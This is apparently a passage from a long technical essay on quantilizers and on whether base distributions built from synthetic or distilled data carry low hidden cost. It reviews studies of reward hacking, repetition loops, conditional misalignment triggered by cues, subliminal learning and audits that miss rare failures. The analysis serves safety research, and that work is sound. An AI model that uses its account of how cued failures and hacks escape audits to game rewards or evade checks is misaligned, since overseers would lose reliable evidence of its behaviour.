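The student came to write in a way the teacher almost never did. The loss settled as smoothly as in a successful run, so the training curves didn't reveal this. The cause was present before training. When Cui and colleagues ranked the original student's answers by the teacher's ratings, the top tenth were unusually long and repetitive and almost never correct. In the successful run, which used a different teacher and student, the top-rated answers were shorter and more often correct, and training raised accuracy from 20.9% to 37.1%.

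These results resemble selection from a base distribution. In the successful runs, Cui and colleagues found that the original student could solve every problem the trained student solved, although they gave the original student more attempts. Training mostly changed how often the student gave answers it could already produce. In the failed run, it multiplied the frequency of answers that hit the length limit by 24. A quantilizer built on the original student could produce the same increase only if q were about 4% or less and the teacher's ratings ranked those answers highest.

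*Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a teacher gives high scores to text it would not write. The teacher scores each token given everything the student has already written. Once a sentence has appeared several times, another repetition is the most predictable continuation for both models. One student wrote "I hope it is correct" 149 times. Sixteen repetitions reduced the KL divergence between student and teacher to 1/63 of its earlier value. When the teacher had to continue such a text itself, it kept repeating in 93% of cases. During training, the share of answers with loops rose from 16.8% to 48.4%.

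The divergence per token was low, even though the trusted source would hardly ever have started this behaviour. The same was true of the agent that learned to stay silent in Cohen and colleagues' experiment.

Even without loops, a teacher's ratings are a weak guide to success. Armandpour and colleagues estimated, token by token, which change would most improve a student's chance of a correct answer, and compared it with the change that distillation would make. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means full agreement, agreement averaged between 0.03 and 0.06 for attempts that ended in a wrong answer and about 0.01 or less for attempts that ended in a right one. A bigger teacher may not help much, since Zhan and colleagues found that teachers often rate wrong answers above right ones and that doubling the teacher's size reduced such errors by only a few percentage points.

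Cui and colleagues prevented most of the damage without changing the teacher. In one run, they ignored all answers that reached the length limit. The student recovered from its repetitive phase, and average accuracy on four sets of competition problems rose from 10.2% to 13.2%. In another run, they started from a student that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning and rarely wrote such answers. It never collapsed, and its accuracy reached 16.4%. This fine-tuning usually uses answers written by a teacher, so developers who use it to avoid loops must again make sure that those answers contain no hacks.

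## Whether human origin matters or only a low expected cost

A designer who has removed every known hack from a teacher's answers still has to decide whether to trust the rest. One view is that a base distribution needs only a low expected hidden cost, whoever produced it. Another is that there are reasons to expect a low cost from human behaviour that don't apply to machine-written data. Both can be right, because the first is about what the bound requires and the second is about the evidence that a distribution meets that requirement.

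### Two identical distributions

Suppose two base distributions are identical in every situation, but one was learned from samples written by people and the other from samples written by a model trained by reinforcement learning. A quantilizer's choices depend only on the base probabilities, the proxy scores and q, so quantilizers that use these two distributions with the same proxy and q behave identically. They therefore have the same cost bound and the same actual rate of harm.

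Human origin can affect the expected cost only by changing the probabilities of outputs. An output's cost could depend on its apparent source, since readers might check a machine's advice more carefully than a person's, but both quantilizers are machines and their users would see the same text.

A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* similarly regards quantilizers as safer than other optimizers when the training distribution is already safe, but does not expect them to make a generative model safer than it was. On this view, an unsafe training distribution would be a bigger problem than the safety lost through selection.

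In practice, nobody can establish that two distributions are identical. Suppose the machine-made distribution differs from the human one only in that one output in a million is harmful and has the highest proxy score. A tester who draws 10,000 samples has a 1% chance of seeing that output, yet a quantilizer with q = 0.001 produces it once in 1,000 draws.

Very large harms make testing harder still. According to another comment on the same post, the guarantee is lost if the hidden cost of an action has no upper limit. Strictly, the theorem requires only a finite expected cost, but a designer who estimates that cost from samples needs some limit. If a harm occurs once in 10 million outputs, a million samples will miss it about 90% of the time, but if its cost is 10 million units, it still adds 1 to the expected cost. The designer needs some other reason to believe that unseen harms are rare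 or mild, and knowing where the data came from may provide one.

### Three claims behind the trust in people

The case for human behaviour combines three claims, any of which could fail without the others:

- **Record:** Other people have watched how humans ordinarily act for a very long time, and have seen most of the consequences.
- **Independence:** The people did not choose their actions to score well on the proxy that the quantilizer uses.
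- **Limited reach:** A single person can usually do only a limited amount of harm.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue mainly from the human record that an advanced system trained to imitate humans would very probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. An imitator that gained such control and accepted extinction would be easy to tell apart from a human, so training for accurate imitation discourages this behaviour.

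This argument conflates what people want with what they can do. Many people seek wealth and power, and perhaps nobody has taken control of the world because nobody could. The record is good evidence of restraint where people have had the opportunity to do harm. For example, millions of accountants have had the chance to steal from their employers, so the frequency of theft shows how often they do. For harms that no person has been able to cause, the record shows little about restraint, and the argument depends on people's limited ability to cause them.

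Cohen and Hutter themselves rely on humans' limited reach to answer another worry, that a text imitator might write a story about a superintelligent AI and act it out. A human author can describe such a character taking over a fictional world but doesn't know how to take over the real one, so an accurate imitation of the author's text would not contain a working plan. This protection weakens as the human's ability increases. In Jermyn's example, a very capable and well-meaning biologist might invent something useful that also makes engineered pandemics more likely.

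Independence matters because it makes a high proxy score less likely to signal hidden harm. MIRI gives the example of an AI system that is told to cure cancer and does so by raising the rate of another fatal illness. A quantilizer is unlikely to choose that plan if the plan has very low probability in its base distribution. That is the case when the distribution is based on what doctors do, because doctors care about more than cancer rates. A model that had been rewarded for lowering cancer rates might give the plan a higher probability.

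People sometimes optimize for the proxy too. Salespeople work towards targets, and some web pages exist mainly to rank well in search results. A quantilizer that ranked web text by expected search traffic would select from pages that people had already written to attract that traffic.

### How much of this synthetic data keeps

The claims hold better for some kinds of data than for others. Nobody has measured the three properties directly, so these assessments are inferences from how developers make the data.

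| Writer of the responses | Record | Independence from the proxy | Limited reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| People demonstrating the task | Long | Usually | Yes |
| People, with requests added later by a model | Long, but not as answers to those requests | Usually, until a model rates the pairs | Yes |
| A pretrained text predictor | Covers the people it imitates, but not its own errors | Mostly | Mostly |
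| A teacher trained on a reward | Only the teacher's own | Poor if its reward resembles the proxy | Weaker as its abilities exceed people's |

Much of the argument for a human base distribution also applies to a pretrained predictor if people wrote nearly all its training text. The GPT-3 model used in Self-Instruct comes close to meeting this condition, but later predictors such as DeepSeek-V3-Base were also trained on some answers generated by optimized models.

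Prompting also weakens the link. In a short forum post, Carey observes that models such as GPT-3, which generate humanlike text, can be treated as quantilizers with a very low q, equal to the chance that a human would write the prompt. This is because the probability of a continuation given a prompt is the probability of the whole text divided by the probability of the prompt. If people write a prompt once in 10 million documents, prompting can make a text that begins with it 10 million times as likely as it is in human writing overall. If we know only that human writing is mostly harmless, our bound on expected cost must include that factor. Selecting the best tenth of the continuations raises the factor to 100 million.

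A safer estimate would come from what people write in that particular situation, but there may be no record of people responding to an unusual prompt. Instruction data can help, since it consists of responses to the kinds of request that a model will receive. However, it shows what people write only for the requests that people actually answered.

If the teacher was trained on a reward, independence is usually the first claim to fail. When a developer trains the teacher to pass a programming test and later ranks the student's answers with the same test, the proxy has already shaped the base distribution. Using a different proxy restores some independence, unless both proxies were trained on similar human ratings. For example, a teacher trained only on mathematics has had little chance to learn how to exploit a reward model for poetry.

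One of Cohen and Hutter's arguments is also weaker for synthetic and distilled data. It addresses the worry that an imitator might learn to pursue a goal optimally because "do this optimally" is simpler to describe than "do this as a human would". They answer that human data clearly does not fit the optimal description, and that an imitator would detect the difference. It would also be hard to assemble a dataset of optimal human actions, because people generally can't tell which actions are optimal.

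An automatic test can pick out high-scoring actions even when people can't. Data from a teacher trained on that test, and filtered with it, fits the description "do whatever passes" far better than human demonstrations do. It doesn't follow that a student would adopt passing the test as a general aim. But Cohen and Hutter dismissed the worry for human data because a student with such an aim would obviously imitate that data poorly, and this would no longer be obvious for data selected by the test.

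### A deployed model's own record

If a model has served the public for a long time without causing much harm, its behaviour might replace human behaviour as the trusted source. There would be plenty of observations, because a widely used model can answer more requests in a day than a person answers in a lifetime, and its developer can store every answer. A designer can also draw new samples from a model in an invented situation, which is rarely possible with people.

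Such a record covers less calendar time. Some harms take years to appear, such as those from poor medical advice or from a security flaw in widely copied code. Developers often replace a model before then, and each new model starts a new record. The record also applies only to the model that produced it. A student trained on that model's answers may have faults that the teacher lacks, and testers may miss them, as they could miss the backdoor that appeared only after a female name.

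Human and chatbot records also differ in who checks them and what they can detect. Courts, auditors and colleagues investigate human misconduct, sometimes long after the event. Much of a chatbot's record consists of ratings and complaints from users, who can report only what they notice. Gudibande and colleagues found that crowdworkers often missed confident factual errors, so a chatbot can draw few complaints even when it often has the very flaws that a proxy fails to measure.

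Copies of one model also share their weaknesses. A thousand copies of one trading model might all make the same rare mistake on the same morning, which is unlikely for a thousand traders with different habits. If the harm depends on many copies acting together, an estimate based on records of individual decisions will be too low.

Even sampling settings can narrow the range of answers recorded. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025), a paper on training models with ranked rewards, sampled comparison answers at temperature 1 with no cut-off, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. It evaluated a version of Llama at the recommended temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9. The lower temperature makes likely tokens likelier, and the top-p setting removes the least likely tokens once the others account for 90% of the probability.

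Sampling settings have a large effect on rare behaviour. Suppose the next token is harmless with a probability of 99% and starts a harmful answer with a probability of 1%. At temperature 0.6 the harmful token's probability falls to about 0.05%, and with a top-p of 0.9 it never appears. A record collected with those settings could contain no harmful answers, although a quantilizer sampling at temperature 1 would still have the harmful answer among its options. In early experiments, the researchers also found that cooler sampling made the comparison answers' rewards less varied and led to worse results. A designer who wants good options therefore has a reason to use the settings that the record does not cover.

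A deployed model's record can therefore be evidence that the base distribution has a low expected cost, provided the model, the settings, any safety filters and the kinds of request stay the same. Trust in a person usually covers a wider range of situations, but for a narrow, repetitive task the model's record may be better evidence than a few hundred human demonstrations.

### Safe people and an unsafe imitation

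Cohen and colleagues assume that the human demonstrators are safe, at least in the sense that they never cause the outcomes the designer fears. Human origin still doesn't guarantee safety, because the agent has only an imitation of the demonstrators. By the theorem described earlier, even an ideal imitator allows a reward-maximizing plan once something unprecedented happens.

How much room it leaves depends on Δ, the number of extra bits needed to describe the switch to that plan. Δ has four parts: the shortest description of the reward, the shortest description of the event, the description of a number that sets how close to the maximum the plan must come, and a small constant for the code that searches for the plan. None of these depends on how safe the demonstrators were.

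A longer record raises Δ only very slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They suggest comparing the simplest new event in the last month of an adult's life with the simplest in the second month after birth. Developers of self-driving cars face this problem in practice, since their enormous datasets still don't cover every road condition.

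The closest practical evidence is the Mixtral experiment, in which an agent playing a teacher learned to say nothing. GPT-3.5-turbo compared the transcripts' complexity and quality.

| Transcripts compared | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Original model and cap-10 agent | Original, 84.7% | Original, 71.0% |
| Original model and cap-20 agent | Original, 88.7% | Original, 96.0% |
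| Cap-10 agent and cap-20 agent | Cap-10, 82.3% | Cap-10, 85.7% |

More optimization made the behaviour worse and simpler, as the theory suggests. With a KL cap of 20, the agent also switched from double to single spacing. The switch added to the KL divergence only once, and it fitted more silent exchanges, each with its own reward, into the 256 tokens of a conversation. When the researchers made conversations longer but kept the same total cap, empty replies were about as frequent as before with a cap of 10 and more frequent with a cap of 20, even though the average divergence per token fell.

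The experiment was small, with three agents at a cap of 20 and four at a cap of 10, and the researchers dropped one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others. The caps also allow far more selection than a typical quantilizer would use. If there are no ties, a quantilizer's KL divergence from its base distribution is ln(1/q), which is 2.3 for q = 0.1 and 4.6 for q = 0.01. A divergence of 10 corresponds to a q of about one in 22,000, and 20 to about one in 485 million. But divergence adds up over a conversation, so an agent that selects at each step can pass the lower cap within five replies, where quantilizing with q = 0.1 can bring the total to 11.5.

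The form of the restraint also matters, even if the base distribution imitates safe people perfectly. Cohen and colleagues analyse a cap on total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outcomes. Under such a cap, only the actions that maximize the proxy become more likely. With a cap of 1%, an agent could raise the probability of its highest-scoring plan from one in a billion to about 1%, a factor of about 10 million. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could raise it only to one in 100 million.

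Natural-sounding text can hide such a change. The forum post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* gives the impression that bizarre solutions were common in the game-playing systems of the 2010s and are less common in language models, and asks whether scale, human imitation or the newer training objectives explain the difference. A commenter replies that the KL penalty mainly keeps sentences natural and does little to restrain long-term plans, so a model can still write good paragraphs that lead to blatant reward hacking. The *Countdown-Code* experiments, in which models returned well-formed programs with altered tests, fit that description.

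In a forum discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one commenter points out that normal behaviour isn't necessarily safe. Another objects to human imitation because people can judge results they couldn't produce themselves. They would gladly reward a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if they would never take some of the steps themselves. A human base distribution makes such steps rare whether they are harmful or brilliant. Cohen and colleagues accept part of this objection, noting that any penalty against radically inhuman behaviour could limit what a superhuman system achieves.

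Their own remedy is a more cautious imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) instead discourages novel behavior through the agent's beliefs about reward. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes they could fall as low as −L, where L is large. After a long run of high rewards, it avoids new schemes that might bring such a loss. For example, suppose it now receives 0.9, a new plan would yield 1 if it worked, and L is 99. The agent refuses the plan if it thinks the chance of getting −99 instead is above 0.1%, because the expected reward is then below 0.9. The agent can also hand control to a safe mentor, so the designer still needs a mentor they can trust.

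### Selecting among a predictor's errors

A more accurate imitator does not solve the problem by itself, and can make it more visible in one respect. Suppose a model predicts a person so well that it gives 99.9% probability to the one action the person would take. The remaining 0.1% is the model's own errors, actions the person would not take. If those errors all have higher proxy scores than the person's real choice, they make up 1% of the actions a quantilizer selects at q = 0.1 and all of them at q = 0.001.

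For selection to work as intended, the variation in the base distribution has to come from people. One way to get it is to imitate many people instead of one. Another is to predict one person's choice repeatedly, each time changing details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of a list of options or a random word the person has just thought of. People overlook many good plans because they don't think of them, and these small changes might bring such plans to mind. Small changes can also make a prediction misleading, so imagining a slightly colder room is a poor way to vary a prediction about whether someone will wear a jacket.

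A pretrained language model partly avoids the objection because the text it continues usually doesn't identify the author, so it spreads its probability over answers that different people might give. Fine-tuning on one teacher's responses removes much of that variation. ChatGPT, for instance, used lists so consistently that its students learned to do the same. If the teacher nearly always answers a request in one way, a larger share of the student's unusual answers will be copying errors, and a quantilizer with a small q will choose from those. This inference suggests that the objection applies more strongly to a student of one teacher than to a model that imitates many people.

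The best use of an accurate imitator may therefore be a q close to 1. Cohen and Hutter's confidence in imitators is also compatible with Cohen's warnings about optimizing against them. If a harmful plan has a probability of one in a billion, someone who samples a few thousand answers is very unlikely to draw it, but a search for the highest score could well select it.

### Harms that the makers can name

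Synthetic data has an advantage over human data because its makers can decide what to leave out. People write insults, stereotypes and dangerous instructions, and a model that imitates them faithfully will too. A developer who knows about these harms can discard bad answers or have the model revise its answers, as in Constitutional AI. For these harms, a synthetic base distribution can easily have a lower expected cost than a human one, and the identical-distributions test gives no reason to prefer the human one.

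The usual reply concerns harms that nobody thought to name. In an episode of the podcast AXRP (2023), a speaker compares copying a painting by repeating the process that produced it with copying it by taking a photograph. The photograph is the better copy in every respect that a camera records. The speaker argues that the trouble in copying human values comes from aspects people don't know to record, and that repeating the process is more likely to preserve those. Human demonstrations correspond to repeating the process, and data made to satisfy a list of rules corresponds to the photograph.

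As with repeated curation, the harms that remain after filtering and reward training tend to have high proxy scores, which a quantilizer selects for.

This can reverse the comparison, as an invented example shows. Each harmful output has a cost of 1. The named harm is unrelated to the proxy score, while outputs with the unnamed harm always score highest. The makers of the synthetic data made the named harm 100 times rarer, but the teacher's reward training made the unnamed harm 10 times as common.

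| Quantity | Human base distribution | Synthetic base distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of the named harm | 1% | 0.01% |
| Rate of the unnamed harm | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Expected hidden cost of the base | 0.0101 | 0.0011 |
| Cost bound at q = 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.11 |
| Actual cost at q = 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| Actual cost at q = 0.01 | About 0.02 | About 0.10 |

The synthetic distribution has about a ninth of the human one's expected cost, so its bound is smaller by the same factor for any given q. Plain imitation of the synthetic data is clearly safer than plain imitation of the human data. At q = 0.1 the two quantilizers are about equally safe, and at q = 0.01 the synthetic one does five times as much harm as the human one. Both costs stay within their bounds in every case, as the theorem guarantees. The human bound is very loose because most of the harm in that distribution is unrelated to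 the proxy.

A designer who knows only the two expected costs should still choose the synthetic distribution, since the human distribution might be the one with its harms at the top of the ranking. Evidence about how hidden harm varies with the proxy score could change that choice. Independence is the only part of the case for human data that bears on how harm varies with the score, and it gives designers a reason to ask how a teacher was trained even after measuring its average cost.

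The example also shows that synthetic data is likely to have a real advantage if the makers can name most of the harm, if selection is mild, or if the proxy differs enough from the teacher's reward that the remaining harms don't rank near the top. All three conditions may hold for a customer-service model that must avoid insults and false promises. They are harder to defend for an agent that writes code, is ranked by its tests, and learned from a teacher trained on similar tests.

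### The missing measurement

No published experiment appears to have measured a quantilizer's hidden cost on a base distribution learned from synthetic instruction data. Carey's quantilizers learned from human game-players. The *Countdown-Code* students learned from a model's traces, but the researchers then trained them by reinforcement learning. In a reply to a reader on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, a writer on risk-averse AI says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

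*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* comes close in method. It replaces an answer's raw reward with its rank among answers sampled from a reference model, and the reference models in its experiments had already been through instruction tuning. If the ranks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the exact optimum with a KL penalty of weight b makes no answer more than

1 / (b(1 − e^(−1/b)))

times as likely as the reference model does. For b = 0.1 this is almost exactly 10, the same limit as for a quantilizer with q = 0.1. With raw rewards between 0 and 1, the general limit for the same b was about 22,000. Ranking therefore gives the ideal solution a useful cap, although real training only approximates that solution, and a method for raising rewards does not by itself measure hidden cost.

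One could test this directly by learning one base distribution from people and another from a reward-trained teacher, choosing tasks on which their average hidden costs are equal, and quantilizing both with the same proxy at several values of q. The two would then have the same cost bound at each q. If the synthetic version did more harm than the human one as q fell, its hidden costs would be more concentrated among the high-scoring outputs. If the two did equal harm, a designer would have less reason to pay for human demonstrations on those tasks.

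## Ways to show that a synthetic base distribution has low cost

Until someone runs that comparison, a designer who wants to quantilize a model trained on synthetic data needs other evidence that the base distribution's expected hidden cost is low. Most of the available methods provide such evidence, and some also help ensure that the quantilizer samples from the same distribution that people judged. Most were developed for other purposes, so the calculations below that apply them to a quantilizer are inferences.

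### Counting failures in a sample

The simplest method is to sample answers from the student model and check them for failures. If failures occur with frequency p, the chance that N independent samples contain none is about e^(−pN), which falls to 5% when pN is 3. An auditor who finds no failures can therefore be 95% confident that p is below 3/N. For 10,000 samples this limit is 0.03%, but a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can make failures up to 100 times as frequent, which raises the limit to 3%.

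To show that a quantilizer's failure rate is below 1%, an auditor needs 3,000 clean samples from the base distribution for q = 0.1, 30,000 for q = 0.01 and 300,000 for q = 0.001. Checking the quantilizer's own answers takes less reading, because 300 clean ones give the same 1% limit for any q. However, producing those 300 answers with q = 0.01 still requires drawing and scoring about 30,000 candidates. The result also applies only to the proxy and q tested, while an audit of the base distribution covers every proxy.

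Both audits test the student itself, so they include any faults it picked up through imperfect copying. But they give an upper bound only on the failure rate, which the auditor has to multiply by the worst possible harm to bound expected cost. If a single answer could do 10,000 units of harm, the expected cost could still be as high as 3 units after 10,000 clean samples. The bound also covers only failures that reviewers recognize. If they notice half of them, the bound on the failure rate doubles from 0.03% to 0.06%, and there is no bound for a kind of failure they never notice.

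Counting very rare failures takes many samples, even when a program can recognize them. *PosteriorBench* (2026) describes drawing 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts, a billion in total, from a model with 0.8 billion parameters. Simple text searches then labelled seven behaviours, such as swearing or switching to Chinese. The purpose was to test ways of finding examples with less computation, including training the model on the few responses that show a behaviour and writing a system prompt that brings it out. An auditor can use such methods to see what a failure looks like, but a search that finds nothing doesn't put an upper bound on how often the failure occurs.

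In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test query is to produce a given bad behaviour. They then measure how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries, and extrapolate to a much larger set. The forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested, including requests for help with dangerous chemistry. The forecasts assume that later queries resemble the tested ones.

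### Failures that need a cue

A model can pass an audit because the test questions lack a cue that triggers its bad behaviour. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied this in models with emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may also give dangerous medical advice. Two common remedies are mixing harmless examples into the training data and training on harmless examples afterwards. The table shows how often GPT-4o gave misaligned answers after each remedy.

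| Training data | Ordinary questions | Questions with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes without fish | 0% | 8.7% (a question about a fishing trip) |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% (answer requested as a Python string) |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | Below 0.4% | 25.0% (same request) |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Near 0% | 0.41% (same request) |

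The second remedy worked much better than the first, though it did not remove the behaviour completely. The model trained on fish recipes did as well as the original on a standard test of truthfulness, so that test did not reveal the problem.

These results weaken the case for diluting a teacher's faults by mixing in human data. The mixture limits how common an output can become if the student copies its data exactly, but a real student may learn to behave differently in different contexts.

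Suppose a model misbehaves only when a request contains a certain cue, and then 22.3% of the time. If one request in 10,000 contains the cue, an audit of 10,000 ordinary requests has about an 80% chance of finding no failures. The audit's upper limit on the failure rate is still correct as an average over ordinary requests. But someone whose work always involves the cue would see the failure often, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could give that person a bad answer every time.

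An auditor with the fine-tuning data can take test cues from it, for instance by asking questions in the format of the code examples, but is unlikely to guess those cues from the finished model alone. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that contained answers in the persona of Hitler, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Some of the resulting models called themselves Hitler when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

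### Removing hacks before fine-tuning

Filtering the training data can lower the base distribution's cost if the filter detects something the reward misses. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) looks for reward hacking in how a response would change the model's weights, because the written reasoning can look sound even when the model cheated. In the paper's mathematics task, the prompt contained the right answer disguised as a problem number, and the model could copy it and write a plausible derivation.

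Their method has four steps:

1. For each response, they compute the gradient, the direction in which the model's weights would have to move to make that response more likely. They do this only for small adapters on five layers.
2. They compress each gradient into a shorter list of numbers, the fingerprint.
3. An algorithm sorts the fingerprints into two groups.
4. A strong language model, standing in for a human expert, reads the 16 responses nearest the centre of each group and decides which group contains the hacks.

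Wang and colleagues measured detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of hacks found with the share of alarms that are correct. On programming tasks, the fingerprints scored around 80%. TRACE, which cuts the reasoning short to see how early it leads to a rewarded answer, scored about 60%, and a language model that read the reasoning scored about 10%. On logic questions, the scores were around 80%, 60% and 40%, in the same order.

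They then stopped reinforcement learning before hacking became dominant, sampled answers that earned the reward, filtered them and fine-tuned the model on the answers that remained. For mathematics and code, the table gives the share of test problems the model solved without relying on the leaked answer, and for logic it gives ordinary accuracy.

| Training | Mathematics | Code | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
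| Model at the stopping point | 30.5% | 19.6% | 45.6% |
| Fine-tuned on randomly chosen rewarded answers | 32.0% | 15.9% | 48.3% |
| Fine-tuned on answers chosen by TRACE | 35.0% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Fine-tuned on answers chosen by fingerprint | 37.1% | 23.3% | 53.5% |
| Reinforcement learning continued with no filter | 5.7% | 16.2% | 44.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on prompts without leaks | 48.4% | 36.5% | Not applicable |

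In mathematics, 88% of the answers chosen by fingerprint were genuine, compared with 71% for TRACE. The remaining 12% were hacks, which would still be a serious problem for a quantilizer. If a student hacked at that rate and each hack counted as a harm of 1, the cost bound would exceed 1 for any q below 12%. In *Countdown-Code*, a 1.2% share of hacks was enough for later reinforcement learning to make hacking the normal behaviour in some students.

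The fingerprints also became less accurate once more than 90% of the responses were hacks, because the sorting algorithm tends to produce groups of similar size. This tendency would probably also reduce accuracy when hacks are as rare as they were in o4-mini's data. Wang and colleagues used only a model's own responses, so using a student's gradients to detect hacks in another model's traces remains untested.

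### Choosing the teacher and restraining the student

Filtering out visible faults doesn't stop subliminal learning, but using a teacher from another model family makes it less likely. Blank and colleagues trained Qwen on number lists from an OLMo teacher with a preference for cats. The rate at which Qwen named cats went from 2.0% before training to 1.2% after. With Qwen as the teacher and OLMo as the student, the rate went from 1.5% to 1.7%.

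*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports a larger set of experiments with small models from the Pythia and OLMo families, in which teachers again passed on a favourite animal through numbers. The table counts the students that became more likely to name the animal than any student of an ordinary teacher, and gives the increases in percentage points for those students only.

| Teacher and student | Share of students affected | Median increase | Largest increase |
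|---|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different initial weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

A teacher from a different model family than the student is clearly safer, but some effect remained across families, and more students were affected than chance alone would explain. On-policy distillation also passed on preferences. An unrelated teacher doesn't protect against visible faults, since o4-mini's hacks spread to Qwen models.

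Training on an unrelated teacher's text may also have a drawback. In their work on cues, Dubiński and colleagues told models to answer trivia questions wrongly, then trained GPT-4.1 on those answers. When they later gave GPT-4.1 the same instruction with unrelated questions, 21.6% of its answers were misaligned if Qwen3-32B had written the training answers, but only 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. DeepSeek-V3.1 also gave fewer misaligned answers when trained on its own text, but Qwen3-32B did not. Including the teacher's reasoning in the training data also helped, for example by lowering DeepSeek-V3.1's rate from 6.3% to 3.1%.

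Developers can also change how the student trains. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* proposes "liminal training", which adds a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty has full weight for the first of three passes through the data, then declines steadily to zero. The tests covered five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Result, averaged over five models | Ordinary fine-tuning | Liminal training |
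|---|---|---|
| Rise in the probability of naming the teacher's animal, trained on numbers | 3.0 points | 0.2 points |
| The same, trained on worked mathematics solutions | 3.32 points | 0.85 points |
| Gain in mathematics accuracy | 23.0 points | 22.2 points |

Paraphrasing the prompts and freezing some of the model's layers worked less consistently. In a further test, a student learned from a teacher's French solutions to mathematics problems. With ordinary fine-tuning, the student answered English questions in French 74.6% of the time, averaged over training. With liminal training this stayed at its original rate of 5.5%, though accuracy in mathematics rose to only 51.8% instead of 59.1%. The timing of the penalty matters, since applying it only in the last pass left the rate of French answers at 39.1%.

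This seems to contradict Feng and colleagues, who found that penalties strengthen subliminal learning, but the two studies used different methods. Feng and colleagues mostly penalized changes to the weights, whereas liminal training penalizes changes to the output probabilities. They also chose the learning rate that produced the most transfer for each penalty, which could cancel out any protection from slower learning. Nobody has tested liminal training under those conditions. Its inventors also tried to study misalignment but could not reliably transmit it to a student model, so there is no evidence that the method blocks harmful traits.

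Feng and colleagues recommend that auditors of synthetic data consider how developers will use it, since the same data can have almost no effect in one training run and a strong effect in another. They also advise testing the student with everyday requests. Many of their students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal in ordinary answers.

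### Comparing the student with an older model

Another option is to compare the student with an older pretrained model that people have reason to trust, such as one trained before text from optimized models was common. If the older model has an expected hidden cost of k and the student makes no output more than M times as likely as the older model does, then the student's expected cost is at most Mk and the quantilizer's is at most Mk/q. Anyone with both models can compute the density ratio for a given output by multiplying its token probabilities under each model and dividing the student's product by the older model's.

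The maximum density ratio is hard to find. An output might have a probability of one in 10 million under the student and one in 10 trillion under the older model. Its density ratio would then be a million, but 100,000 samples from the student would have only a 1% chance of including it. A deliberate search might find outputs with high ratios, but it can't rule out higher ones.

Some privacy software adds random noise to people's data, and the strength of its protection depends on the logarithm of a maximum density ratio. In *On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy*, Gorla, Jalouzot and colleagues (2022) prove that for any method of estimating that strength from samples alone, and any margin of error, there are distributions on which the estimate is very likely to be wrong by more than that margin. Estimation becomes possible if the probabilities change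 smoothly over a limited range of numbers, but no comparable result is known for text. Access to a language model's token probabilities solves only part of the problem, because there are too many possible outputs to check.

Samples can still support a weaker bound. Choose a threshold R and suppose that none of N samples from the student has a density ratio above it. With 95% confidence, the student then gives such outputs a total probability of at most 3/N. If no output can do more than B units of harm, the student's expected cost is at most

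Rk + 3B/N,

because outputs below the threshold contribute at most Rk and those above it at most 3B/N. With R = 10, k = 0.0001, B = 1 and N = 30,000, this is 0.0011, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an expected cost of at most 1.1%. Nobody has to recognize a harmful answer among the 30,000 samples, although someone still has to establish k.

This comparison works best for short outputs, such as labels or single commands. Over a long response, small differences in the probability of each word multiply into an enormous density ratio, and nearly every sample would exceed a useful threshold. The comparison also doesn't distinguish new skills from new faults. If the older model solves a problem once in a million attempts and the student solves it half the time, some correct solutions must have a ratio of at least 500,000.

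A designer can also impose a maximum density ratio instead of measuring it. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a safe model, an optimized model and a record of how often the safe model's actions broke some rule. It estimates risk by weighting each recorded violation by how much more likely the optimized model is than the safe model to take that action. It begins with a strict cap on this ratio and loosens it as far as possible while the estimated risk, with a safety margin, stays within the user's limit. At run time, the system rejects some proposed actions to enforce the cap.

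Suppose a safe model broke the rule in 10 of 10,000 recorded answers, and the optimized model makes each of those 10 answers three times as likely. The estimated risk is 0.3%, whereas a worst-case calculation with a cap of 10 would allow 1%. The estimate is lower because it uses data on which answers broke the rule. In tests on designing biological molecules, moderate caps sometimes improved the results because the system wasted fewer trials on molecules that could not work.

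The guarantee requires a model already known to be safe and measurable violations, each with an upper limit on its severity. It can control named harms, but a cost that nobody recorded doesn't affect the cap.

### An imitator that asks for help

The pessimistic imitator that could restore the link to a trusted demonstrator comes from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. It supports the premise that the quantilizer samples from the distribution people trust, and it works by acting only where all plausible descriptions of the demonstrator agree. For example, suppose three descriptions remain plausible:

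| Action | First description | Second description | Third description | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
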